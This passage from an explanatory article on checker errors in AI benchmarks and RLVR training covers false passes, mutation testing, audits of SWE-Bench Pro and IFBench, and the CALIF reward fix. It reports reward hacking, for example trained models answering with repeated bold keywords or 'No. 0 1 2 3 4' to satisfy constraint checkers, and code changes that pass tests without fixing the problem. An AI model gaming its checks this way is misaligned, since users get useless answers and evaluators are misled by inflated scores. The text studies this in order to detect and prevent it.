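| We are sorry to keep you waiting. | No | Accepts |
| We will write again when we know more. | No | Accepts |
| Reply to this email if the delay causes you trouble. | No | Accepts |
| We cannot offer refunds for late deliveries. | No | Rejects |
| If you have a question about refunds, reply to this email. | No | Rejects |
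| We will refund your order in full. | Yes | Rejects |
| Expect your refund by Monday. | Yes | Rejects |
| You will get your money back. | Yes | Accepts |
| We will return the full price to your card. | Yes | Accepts |

The owner might dislike "We cannot offer refunds" for other reasons, but the sentence doesn't promise a refund, and the labels cover only that constraint. Counting the verdicts gives a two-by-two table:

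| | Promises no refund | Promises a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 4 | 2 false passes |
| Checker rejects | 2 false fails | 2 |

The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad answers that the checker accepts, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The *false-fail rate* is the share of good answers that it rejects, here 2 of 6, or 33%. You can't measure the false-pass rate on a test set with no bad answers, however large the set is.

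These rates can badly distort a model's score. Suppose 96 out of 100 emails obey the constraint. On average, the checker would accept 64 of those 96 and 2 of the other 4, for a pass rate of 66%. Of the 34 emails it would reject, 32 would be false fails.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give a general form of this calculation. If *p* is the true share of good answers, *a* the false-pass rate and *b* the false-fail rate, then

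observed pass rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

The formula assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. In principle, a tester can solve it for *p* to correct the score. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.333, an observed rate of 0.66 gives the right answer, 0.96, but with *b* = 0.30 it gives 0.80. Ten labeled emails are too few to distinguish a false-fail rate of 30% from one of 33%, so it is usually better to fix a checker this poor than to correct its scores.

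### Hand-labeled answers

A larger version of the same test uses real answers from models. *CAPITU* took 100 verdicts on answers from six models, 53 passes and 47 fails. A person judged whether each answer met the constraint, without seeing the verdict. This person agreed with all the passes but found that eight of the fails had met the constraint.

Five of the eight cases involved bullet lists. The prompts asked only for bullets, but the checker also required a minimum number, which the program that generated the prompts had set at random. Two more involved the Portuguese word "nos", which can mean "us" or "in the". The checker for first-person pronouns counted it as "us" when it meant "in the". In the last case, the checker's list of connecting words was incomplete.

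*CAPITU* reports a false-fail rate of 8%, meaning that 8 of all 100 verdicts were fails given to good answers. For someone reading through a model's failures, the more useful figure is that 17% of the 47 fails were wrong. Under the definition above, the false-fail rate is 13%, or 8 of the 61 good answers. But the audit deliberately included far more fails than a strong model normally produces. If 90% of answers passed and 17% of the fails were wrong, the rate would be about 2%.

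The paper also concludes that its scores are lower bounds, because the audit found no false passes. This is too strong, since the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* cases contains no errors. For 53 passes, that is nearly 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 passes without an error.

Disagreement between annotators also limits precision. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compared a checker with human labels on a balanced set of 200 cases and found two false passes and two false fails, a rate of 2% for each. The two annotators had disagreed on eight of the 200 cases before they settled on final labels. When a checker agrees this closely with the labels, many of the remaining differences may be borderline cases. In this audit, the differences concerned numerical tolerances and whether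 two geometries were equivalent.

It also helps to label why an answer fails. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 820 instructions and answers for testing checkers in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, with labels for the constraints each answer violates. With only an overall label, a checker gets credit for rejecting a bad email for the wrong reason. This matters more when models write the checkers, as in the system that Su and colleagues tested on this set. If a generated program crashes, the model tries to repair it, up to three times by default, before a model judge takes over. A program that runs but counts the wrong thing wouldn't trigger a repair, but labeled answers can help find it.

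Many audits examine only the fails, so they can't find false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 21.7% of the audited fails on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, were acceptable behavior that the answer matching had rejected. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that its authors found while building one test suite for coding agents. Of these, 24 caused false fails and only 2 caused false passes. The authors first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. A surprising fail gives people a reason to look closer, but a wrong pass rarely does, so the 24 to 2 split may reflect where people look as much as how the checkers err.

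### Damaging a correct answer on purpose

*Mutation testing* is a way to find false passes. The tester damages a correct answer in a known way, then runs the checker to see whether the verdict changes.

For the delivery email, one could take a good 110-word email and change it in several ways. Adding "You will get your money back" should make it fail, but the word search misses it. Padding it to 121 words should also make it fail, and a working length checker will catch this. Changing "Friday" to "Tuesday" makes the email wrong, but it still passes because neither checker covers the day, so the tester learns that a check is missing.

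Harmless changes to a response also help test a checker, because they should not change its verdict. Adding an invitation to ask about refunds doesn't violate this constraint, yet it turns a pass into a fail. Gupta and Joshi report an audit that tested checkers of mathematical answers this way, using rewrites that were provably equal to the reference answer. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

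*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) applies mutation testing to two benchmarks for agents that work through apps or a web browser. It edits reference solutions so that some leave requested work undone or incorrect, and others add a change nobody requested, such as filling in a field outside the task. It also gives each task's checker a correct solution to a different task, but doesn't count a pass on this test as a false pass, because its evidence doesn't establish that the original task was still undone.

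In the delivery email example, a friendly 90-word email about new opening hours passes both the length checker and the refund checker without mentioning the delivery. Finding this takes one minute, and it shows that even together, the two checkers don't test whether the email is about what the user requested.

The same approach has exposed serious gaps in checkers for code. *Veritas* (2026), which audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks, removed one block of changes from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. For 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Across the audit, some defects made the checkers too strict, but most made them too lenient.

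Audits based on existing fails, by contrast, mostly find checkers that are too strict. Part of the difference comes from the method, since planted errors are good at revealing false passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, part of it also reflects real differences between checkers. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected format. One such checker had 10.4% false fails and no false passes on a set of mathematics problems. Tests that run a piece of code tend to accept wrong programs, because no set of tests covers every input. The refund checker has both weaknesses, since it searches for one wording and ignores all others.

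A planted error can also fail to make the answer wrong. In the audit of 200 scientific cases, human reviewers disagreed with four of the labels that the authors had assigned when they created the mutations. And a checker can miss an error because the test input happens to hide it. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), tests caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. The other program sorted the user's original list, which it should have left unchanged. The only test for this used a list that was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

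### Comparing two checkers on generated answers

Mutating answers by hand is slow. *Fuzzing* automates it by generating many unusual inputs and running a program on all of them. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are wrong. One way to reduce that work is to run two checkers on the same answers and read only the cases where they disagree.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers of the kind developers use as rewards in RLVR. The study covered arithmetic answers, small Python functions, and tool calls (structured requests from a model to another program, here written in JSON). For each kind, Ray wrote a checker with deliberate bugs and a stricter one without them, then generated bad answers designed to exploit common mistakes. One buggy checker accepted an arithmetic answer if the first number in the text was right.

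Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and counted the false passes after each step:

| Kind of answer | Bad answers | False passes as Ray added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 100 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; still 28 after rejecting contradictory answers; 0 after tightening the numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicate fields; 0 after requiring exactly one JSON object |
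| Python functions | 100 | 55 at first; 26 after requiring the right return value instead of accepting printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests |

Requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the 100 false passes in arithmetic, and the check for contradictions removed none. These counts depend on the order of the checks, because each check is counted only for the errors that earlier ones missed.

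The rates themselves are weak evidence of how checkers perform in real use, because the tasks were toy problems and Ray had planted the bugs. The final zeros show only that the strict checkers rejected these particular bad answers. For tool calls and Python functions, this part of the study contained no good answers, so a program that rejected everything would also have scored zero.

In Ray's test of existing open-source checkers, jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it had also failed to parse any of them. Unlike the tool-call test, the arithmetic test included good answers. The checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 bad answers, and one based on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none, while both accepted all 40 good ones. The 10 disputed answers all contained the right number in ordinary prose, but lacked the marked final answer that Ray required. They are false passes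 only if the user asked for the marking.

For the delivery email, the second checker could search for a longer list, including "money back" and "return the full price", and allow "refund" after "cannot offer". A model would write several hundred emails, and the tester would read those for which the two checkers give different results. An email that says "You will get your money back" would be among them. But both checkers would accept "Friday's order is on the house", so the comparison would not reveal it. To find errors that both checkers make, the tester still has to read some of the emails for which they give the same result.

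### When tests require more than the user asked

Most of the bad checkers described so far require too little. The hidden minimum in the bullet-list checker is the opposite fault, because it enforces something the user never asked for. An audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, found both faults on a large scale.

SWE-Bench Pro takes tasks from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other,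 five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

The agent review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The problems fell into four main categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify, and so reject many programs that work.
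- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts produce false fails, and misleading prompts can too. Low-coverage tests produce false passes. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

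The total could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The pass rates also suggest that broken tasks don't always lower a score. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Low test coverage could explain some of these passes. In other cases, a model may have matched an unstated detail by following the project's conventions, by luck, or because it had seen the published solution in training.

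OpenAI had found serious flaws in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation after the audit.

The cause is largely that such benchmarks take the prompt from a description of a problem and the tests from the change one developer made in response. That developer may have done more than the description asked, or something slightly different. *PAIChecker* (2026) compares descriptions with code changes in two similar datasets and reports a mismatch for 44.3% of 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym and 24.3% of 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual.

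A simple way to find excess requirements is to trace every check to a sentence in the request. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* does this with its tests. In the delivery request, the word count traces to "at most 120 words" and the refund check to "do not promise a refund". A check that the email opens with "Dear customers" traces to nothing in the request and should be removed. A check for placeholders like "[insert new date]" also traces to nothing, but any owner who wants to send the email as it is would agree with it. Whoever writes the checker therefore has to decide whether a model could reasonably have inferred an untraceable requirement, the same standard OpenAI applied to underspecified prompts.

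### Faults in IFEval and IFBench

The same kinds of fault exist in IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reviewed its prompts by hand, drew on reports from other users, and found four kinds of problem:

- **The checker's code.** One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z.
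- **The stored settings.** One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, while its settings specify fewer than six.
- **Typing errors in the prompt.** One prompt asks for exactly six asterisks and then displays seven.
- **Impossible combinations.** One prompt requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

An answer to the prompt about the letter "o" passes only if it breaks the instruction. Dong and colleagues fixed such cases by rewriting the prompt to match the checker's settings. That works for a benchmark whose prompts don't come from real users. If a real user had asked for at least six, the settings would have to change instead.

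They say that a small number of prompts are flawed but give no error rate. Even a small number can matter when models score near the top of the scale. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval in their tests, so it failed about 22 of the 541 prompts. Five faulty prompts could account for almost a quarter of those failures and could easily change the order of two leading models.

Pyatkin and colleagues don't report an error rate for IFBench's 58 checkers either, and later benchmarks have reused that code. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 of the 58 constraints in 1,245 conversations. A strong model got up to eight attempts at each conversation, and the team kept the task only if at least one answer passed every checker. This removes tasks with impossible combinations of constraints or checkers that reject every answer. It can't detect a checker that is too lenient, or one that wrongly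 rejects seven good answers out of eight. A later update to a checker affected three of the tasks, so the guarantee that each task can be passed may not last.

The *CAPITU* audit is therefore the closest thing to a measured error rate for this family of checkers, though it covers different code in a different language. Measuring the rate for IFBench would require sampling answers for each constraint type separately, because each type has its own checker. Five correct answers for each of the 58 types would mean labeling 290 answers. Even then, a checker that wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten would have a 59% chance of accepting all five and going undetected.

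## Comparing passes with what users accept

Suppose the length checker and the refund checker for the delivery email no longer make errors. A model writes 100 emails, and 80 pass both checks. An evaluator can test the claim that the owner could send those 80 without editing by showing the owner each one and asking, "Would you send this as it is?"

If the owner would send 52 of them, the other 28 are false passes for this claim. The 80% pass rate would then overstate by 28 points how often the model writes a usable email, unless the owner would also have sent some of the 20 emails that failed. The owner should read some of those too, since a warm email of 123 words might be fine. Recording why the owner rejected each email also helps, because a reason like "It names a new delivery date" could become another check.

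The owner's answers aren't perfectly reliable either. On a busy day, the owner might refuse an email that would have seemed fine a week earlier. Mixing in emails the company has already sent to customers shows how often this happens, because the owner once accepted all of them.

### Code changes that pass their tests

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of this kind for code. It used SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark that OpenAI had already found to be flawed. Like SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark runs tests on a model's changes to real open-source projects, with 500 reported problems to fix. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

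METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Going by METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 seem to be failed changes included to check for false fails. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which made the models' changes easier to accept.

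The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated these changes 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that they mostly objected to final details. METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it.

The study reports a gap of 34.9 percentage points between tests and maintainers before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Those two figures imply the averages behind them:

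| | Passes the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% ÷ 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

All the human-written changes pass the tests, so the test score's baseline is 100% and the adjustment doesn't change it. After adjustment, about 58% of the passing changes (33.4 out of 57.6) would be acceptable. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of them.

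The division is a special case of the correction formula for checkers, with the maintainers treated as the checker. It assumes that they wrongly reject 32% of acceptable changes and never accept an unacceptable one. If they also accepted 10% of the unacceptable changes, the acceptable share of the passing changes would be 51% instead of 58%. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 changes, which are compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That range alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 24 points.

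The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate barely rose, but many problems moved from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

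If a change passes the tests but leaves the problem unfixed, it is a false pass even for the narrow claim that the model fixed the problem. A clumsy change that works is a false pass only for the wider claim that a maintainer would merge it. Better tests could catch many of the changes that don't fix the problem, but few of the clumsy ones that do.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may reflect unusually strict standards in the project or in that reviewer. False fails, where the tests reject a valid change, were rare by comparison. The 31 failed changes covered 27 problems, and only one of those problems had a false fail, although METR had not selected the 31 at random.

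METR also estimated that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when only the leading models are included. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply to the study, questions the upward trend that METR drew through the acceptance rates, and five models are too few to settle whether that trend is real.

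The study doesn't show that these models can't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers only part of one benchmark and one setup for running the models. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

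*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest newer work, though it doesn't repeat the study. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and turned their own conditions for merging into tests and written criteria. A solution that breaks any essential condition gets zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

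One FrontierCode task shows that code can behave correctly and still be unacceptable. The task was to send all warnings through one new function. For longer warnings, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these longer warnings would move. This fails the benchmark's criteria. But FrontierCode applies the maintainers' criteria automatically, without having them review each change, so it can't show how often they would disagree with its verdicts.

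Anyone who repeats METR's comparison should decide whether to tell the reviewers who wrote the answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how likely they were to accept, without requesting more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% said "likely" or "very likely" if a person had written the change, and 66.9% if an AI had. For code cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. Hiding the author, as METR did, is better for measuring the quality of the answer, but naming the author is better for predicting whether people will use it.

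### Constraints met and requests unanswered

In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues made a similar comparison for IFBench in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, with model judges in place of users. They scored leading models' answers with IFBench's usual measure, the share of prompts whose constraints the answer met under loose scoring. They also averaged ratings of response quality, from 1 to 10, by three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

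Models that met more constraints tended to have lower quality scores. To check whether these models were just worse at answering requests, the researchers also gave models the requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison then scored high on quality. Adding the constraints lowered their scores, and the largest drops were among the models that met the most constraints.

In one extreme example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered a request with a substantive explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00. The checker gave this answer full credit because it contained five numbers.

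The general finding has a problem, however, because the judges rated each answer against the request without the constraint. They could therefore penalize a loss that the user had chosen to accept. In the delivery email example, a judge who doesn't know about the 120-word limit might prefer a 250-word email with advice on tracking orders, since depth is one of the judging criteria. The owner, who asked for a short email, would prefer the 120-word one. Some constraints make a worse answer unavoidable, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.

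The comparison between models has a related weakness, because a model that ignores a difficult constraint can write its normal answer, which fails the check but keeps a high quality score. Some trade-off between passing checks and scoring well on quality would therefore appear even if every model that met a constraint did so with as little loss of quality as possible.

The constraint is no excuse for the DeepSeek answer, because it's easy to write an explanation with exactly five numbers. For less extreme cases, it would be fairer to show the judge the constraint or to compare two answers that both meet it. Yoon and colleagues' training experiments make the second comparison possible.

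### When the checker becomes the reward

For their RLVR experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in their case) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The constraints came from IFEval and from their own 29 training constraints.

They applied RLVR to a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). RLVR raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores fell much less on tests of mathematics (GSM8K, from 84.3 to 83.2) and general knowledge (MMLU, from 68.7 to 66.4).

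In one of their examples, a prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords such as "shoulder", and the word "interview" at least five times. The trained model repeated the required words in bold over and over, which meets all four constraints once the list is long enough, but it never mentioned flowers or prices in the output shown.

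To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second signal from a *preference reward model*, which scores how good an answer is in general. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the score from the reward model, the final reward F is:

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- F = V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was around the reward model's average score. Suppose the length limit is the only constraint on the delivery email, and meeting it gives V = 1. A good 110-word email gets 2, assuming the reward model scores it above 7. A 90-word email about new opening hours gets 0.5 if it scores 7 or lower. An excellent 125-word email gets 0 because it is five words too long, so it still ranks below the useless email about opening hours.

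| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RLVR with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR with the mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the drop in instruction following slight, which is more accurate for IFEval than for IFBench.

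The OLMo 3 family of open models shows the same pattern. Its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three matched pairs that Yoon and colleagues examined, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. These pairs can't show that the checkers caused the decline, because the RLVR stage also included other tasks.

Yoon and colleagues' training runs are better evidence. They trained Tülu 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They ran each Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning before the answer, for five configurations in total. When checkers were the only source of reward, the average share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. But average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every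 configuration.

These runs also help separate the loss of quality caused by meeting a constraint from loss that was avoidable. On prompts where the answer failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average, and meeting the constraint may explain part of that. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the answer had passed both times. The constraints can't explain that loss, because the original models had already met them with better answers.

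In one such case, the user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The model passed this check both before and after training, but its answer went from a short, clear explanation that scored 7 to the single word "config", which scored 1.

### The missing term in the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the decline with Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* an answer. The probability of the answer, given both the request and the constraint, is

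p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is therefore the one that maximizes

log p(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log p(*y* | *x*)

The first term represents whether the answer meets the constraint, which a checker estimates. The second represents how likely the answer would be if the user had made only the request. RLVR with checkers alone rewards only the first term. The email about opening hours scores perfectly on that term but very low on the second, because hardly anyone would write it in reply to a request about a late delivery.

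The model's own probabilities give an estimate of the second term. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer gives a score that doesn't automatically fall as the answer gets longer. But text can score well without being good. When the researchers added this score directly to the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

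Their solution, CALIF, rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a certain range:

1. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The same model computes the average log-probability of both answers as replies to the request alone. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, and the other sets the upper bound.
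3. During training, an answer within the bounds gets its checker reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower bound gets only the checker reward, and one above the upper bound gets zero.

If the bounds come out in the wrong order, there is no bonus, and answers above the upper bound still get zero.

Suppose the bounds for the delivery email are −1.8 and −1.2, and three emails meet the length limit. The one about opening hours scores −4.0 and gets a reward of 1. A good email scores −1.5 and gets 1.1. One that repeats "We are sorry for the delay" nearly 20 times scores −0.6 and gets 0. The bonus is small, but GRPO compares answers within a group, so when every answer meets all its constraints and none exceeds the upper bound, any difference in their rewards comes from the bonus.

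The results below show what each part contributes for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning. The token probabilities are converted from the average log-probabilities that Yoon and colleagues report.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Typical token probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 22% | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 0.3% | 152 |
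| Checkers plus likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 51% | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 0.1% | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 30% | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 24% | 550 |

The model goes back to short, empty answers if the lower bound is removed, while removing the upper bound makes its answers longer and more predictable and lowers their quality. A more common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Yoon and colleagues made this penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the share of prompts with all constraints met rose only to 23.00%.

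Across all five configurations, CALIF raised the average share from 26.98% to 34.64% and raised quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. On prompts where the answers passed both before and after training, quality changed by only 0.01 points. This suggests that the 1.26-point fall in quality came from the checker-only reward, not from how the researchers selected the prompts.

Three other benchmarks grade the models' answers against written criteria that include the constraints themselves, which avoids the problem of judges who don't see what the user asked for. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with checkers alone did so in only 14. CALIF did worse than checkers alone in four comparisons, all of them on format, the category closest to the training constraints.

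CALIF's main drawback is that its gain in constraints met is only 43% of the gain from checkers alone. It needs little extra computing, because it requires no additional model and at most one more pass of the original model over each answer. Yoon and colleagues also tried rewards from model judges, two for each of two models. The judge's reward led to higher quality scores than CALIF in three of these four cases, but to fewer constraints met in all four.

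CALIF also depends on the original model answering the request well, since that model's answers set the bounds. An answer better than anything the original model would write gets no bonus if it is too unusual for that model. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well CALIF would work for the much larger models in the IFBench comparison.

### Training on leaky tests

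Some weak checkers have a smaller effect when used as a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports an experiment on test suites that accept some wrong programs. It was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the main analyses before seeing the data. Two groups of five runs trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 short Python exercises for 400 steps. One group got its reward from the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per exercise.

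The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the other group. But when both groups were scored with the larger test suites on 292 other exercises, the runs with the original tests ended only 0.20 points behind. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Training with the weak tests made the model look better during training but did little measurable damage to its skill.

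Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input the exercise didn't allow, or a time limit. The share was 68.84% in the first version of the audit and fell as the rules for excluding such cases improved. A stricter test suite is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers themselves.

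The model mostly made the rewarded errors before training too. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and, among the programs that passed the original tests, measured how many failed the extra ones. This was a good predictor of where false passes would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). The share of false passes among rewarded answers also stayed flat over the 400 training steps. The model seems to have kept making its earlier mistakes without learning to exploit the tests.

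Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results during training. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and found no growth in false passes, although a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. These results cover only small models and short exercises, and larger models might exploit weak tests in more ways.

The contrast with IFBench probably comes from how easy it is to pass each checker without doing the task. A list of four keywords is much easier to write than a full answer that contains them, and the keyword checker rewards both equally. A program that passes three tests for a short Python exercise usually has to be a serious attempt at the problem. Before training, a tester can look for shortcuts by trying to pass each checker with as little work as possible.

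### Why the verdicts can't reveal their own errors

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyzed mathematically when reward rises while the share of correct answers falls. They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *q*). If training raises *p* from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by 20 percentage points, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%.

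They also prove that the training record can't reveal this, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and model update. Suppose a record contains 1,000 emails, of which 800 passed. The owner might be willing to send all 800, or might refuse half of them. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the record would be the same either way. No method that relies on that record alone can tell which is true, or guarantee fewer wrong passes without also losing correct answers.

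The result also applies to CALIF, because its likelihoods come from the original model and contain no information about what the user accepts. CALIF can still work when the original model answers the request well, but no one can confirm this from the training record.

Someone therefore has to judge some of the passing answers. Moya and colleagues show that such judgments can also correct the training. Their method uses labels for a sample of passing answers to make wrong passes less likely and correct answers more likely, and it works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the checker's reward. In their test with a language model, ordinary RLVR raised the reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline. For the delivery email, this would mean asking the owner to judge new samples of passing emails throughout training, because a model that has learned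 a new way to pass will make errors that the first sample didn't contain.

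## Testing relations between answers

A tester may have thousands of answers to check, and judging them one at a time would take a lot of the owner's time. The tester can find some faults by comparing the answers to two related requests. Suppose two wordings of the delivery request produce two emails, and only one offers free shipping. At least one of the emails is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing what the owner would accept. Software testers call this approach *metamorphic testing*.

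### Testing without knowing the right output

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method partly for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A large network may have far too many routes to confirm that none is shorter. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be the same length as the shortest route from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, it is faulty.

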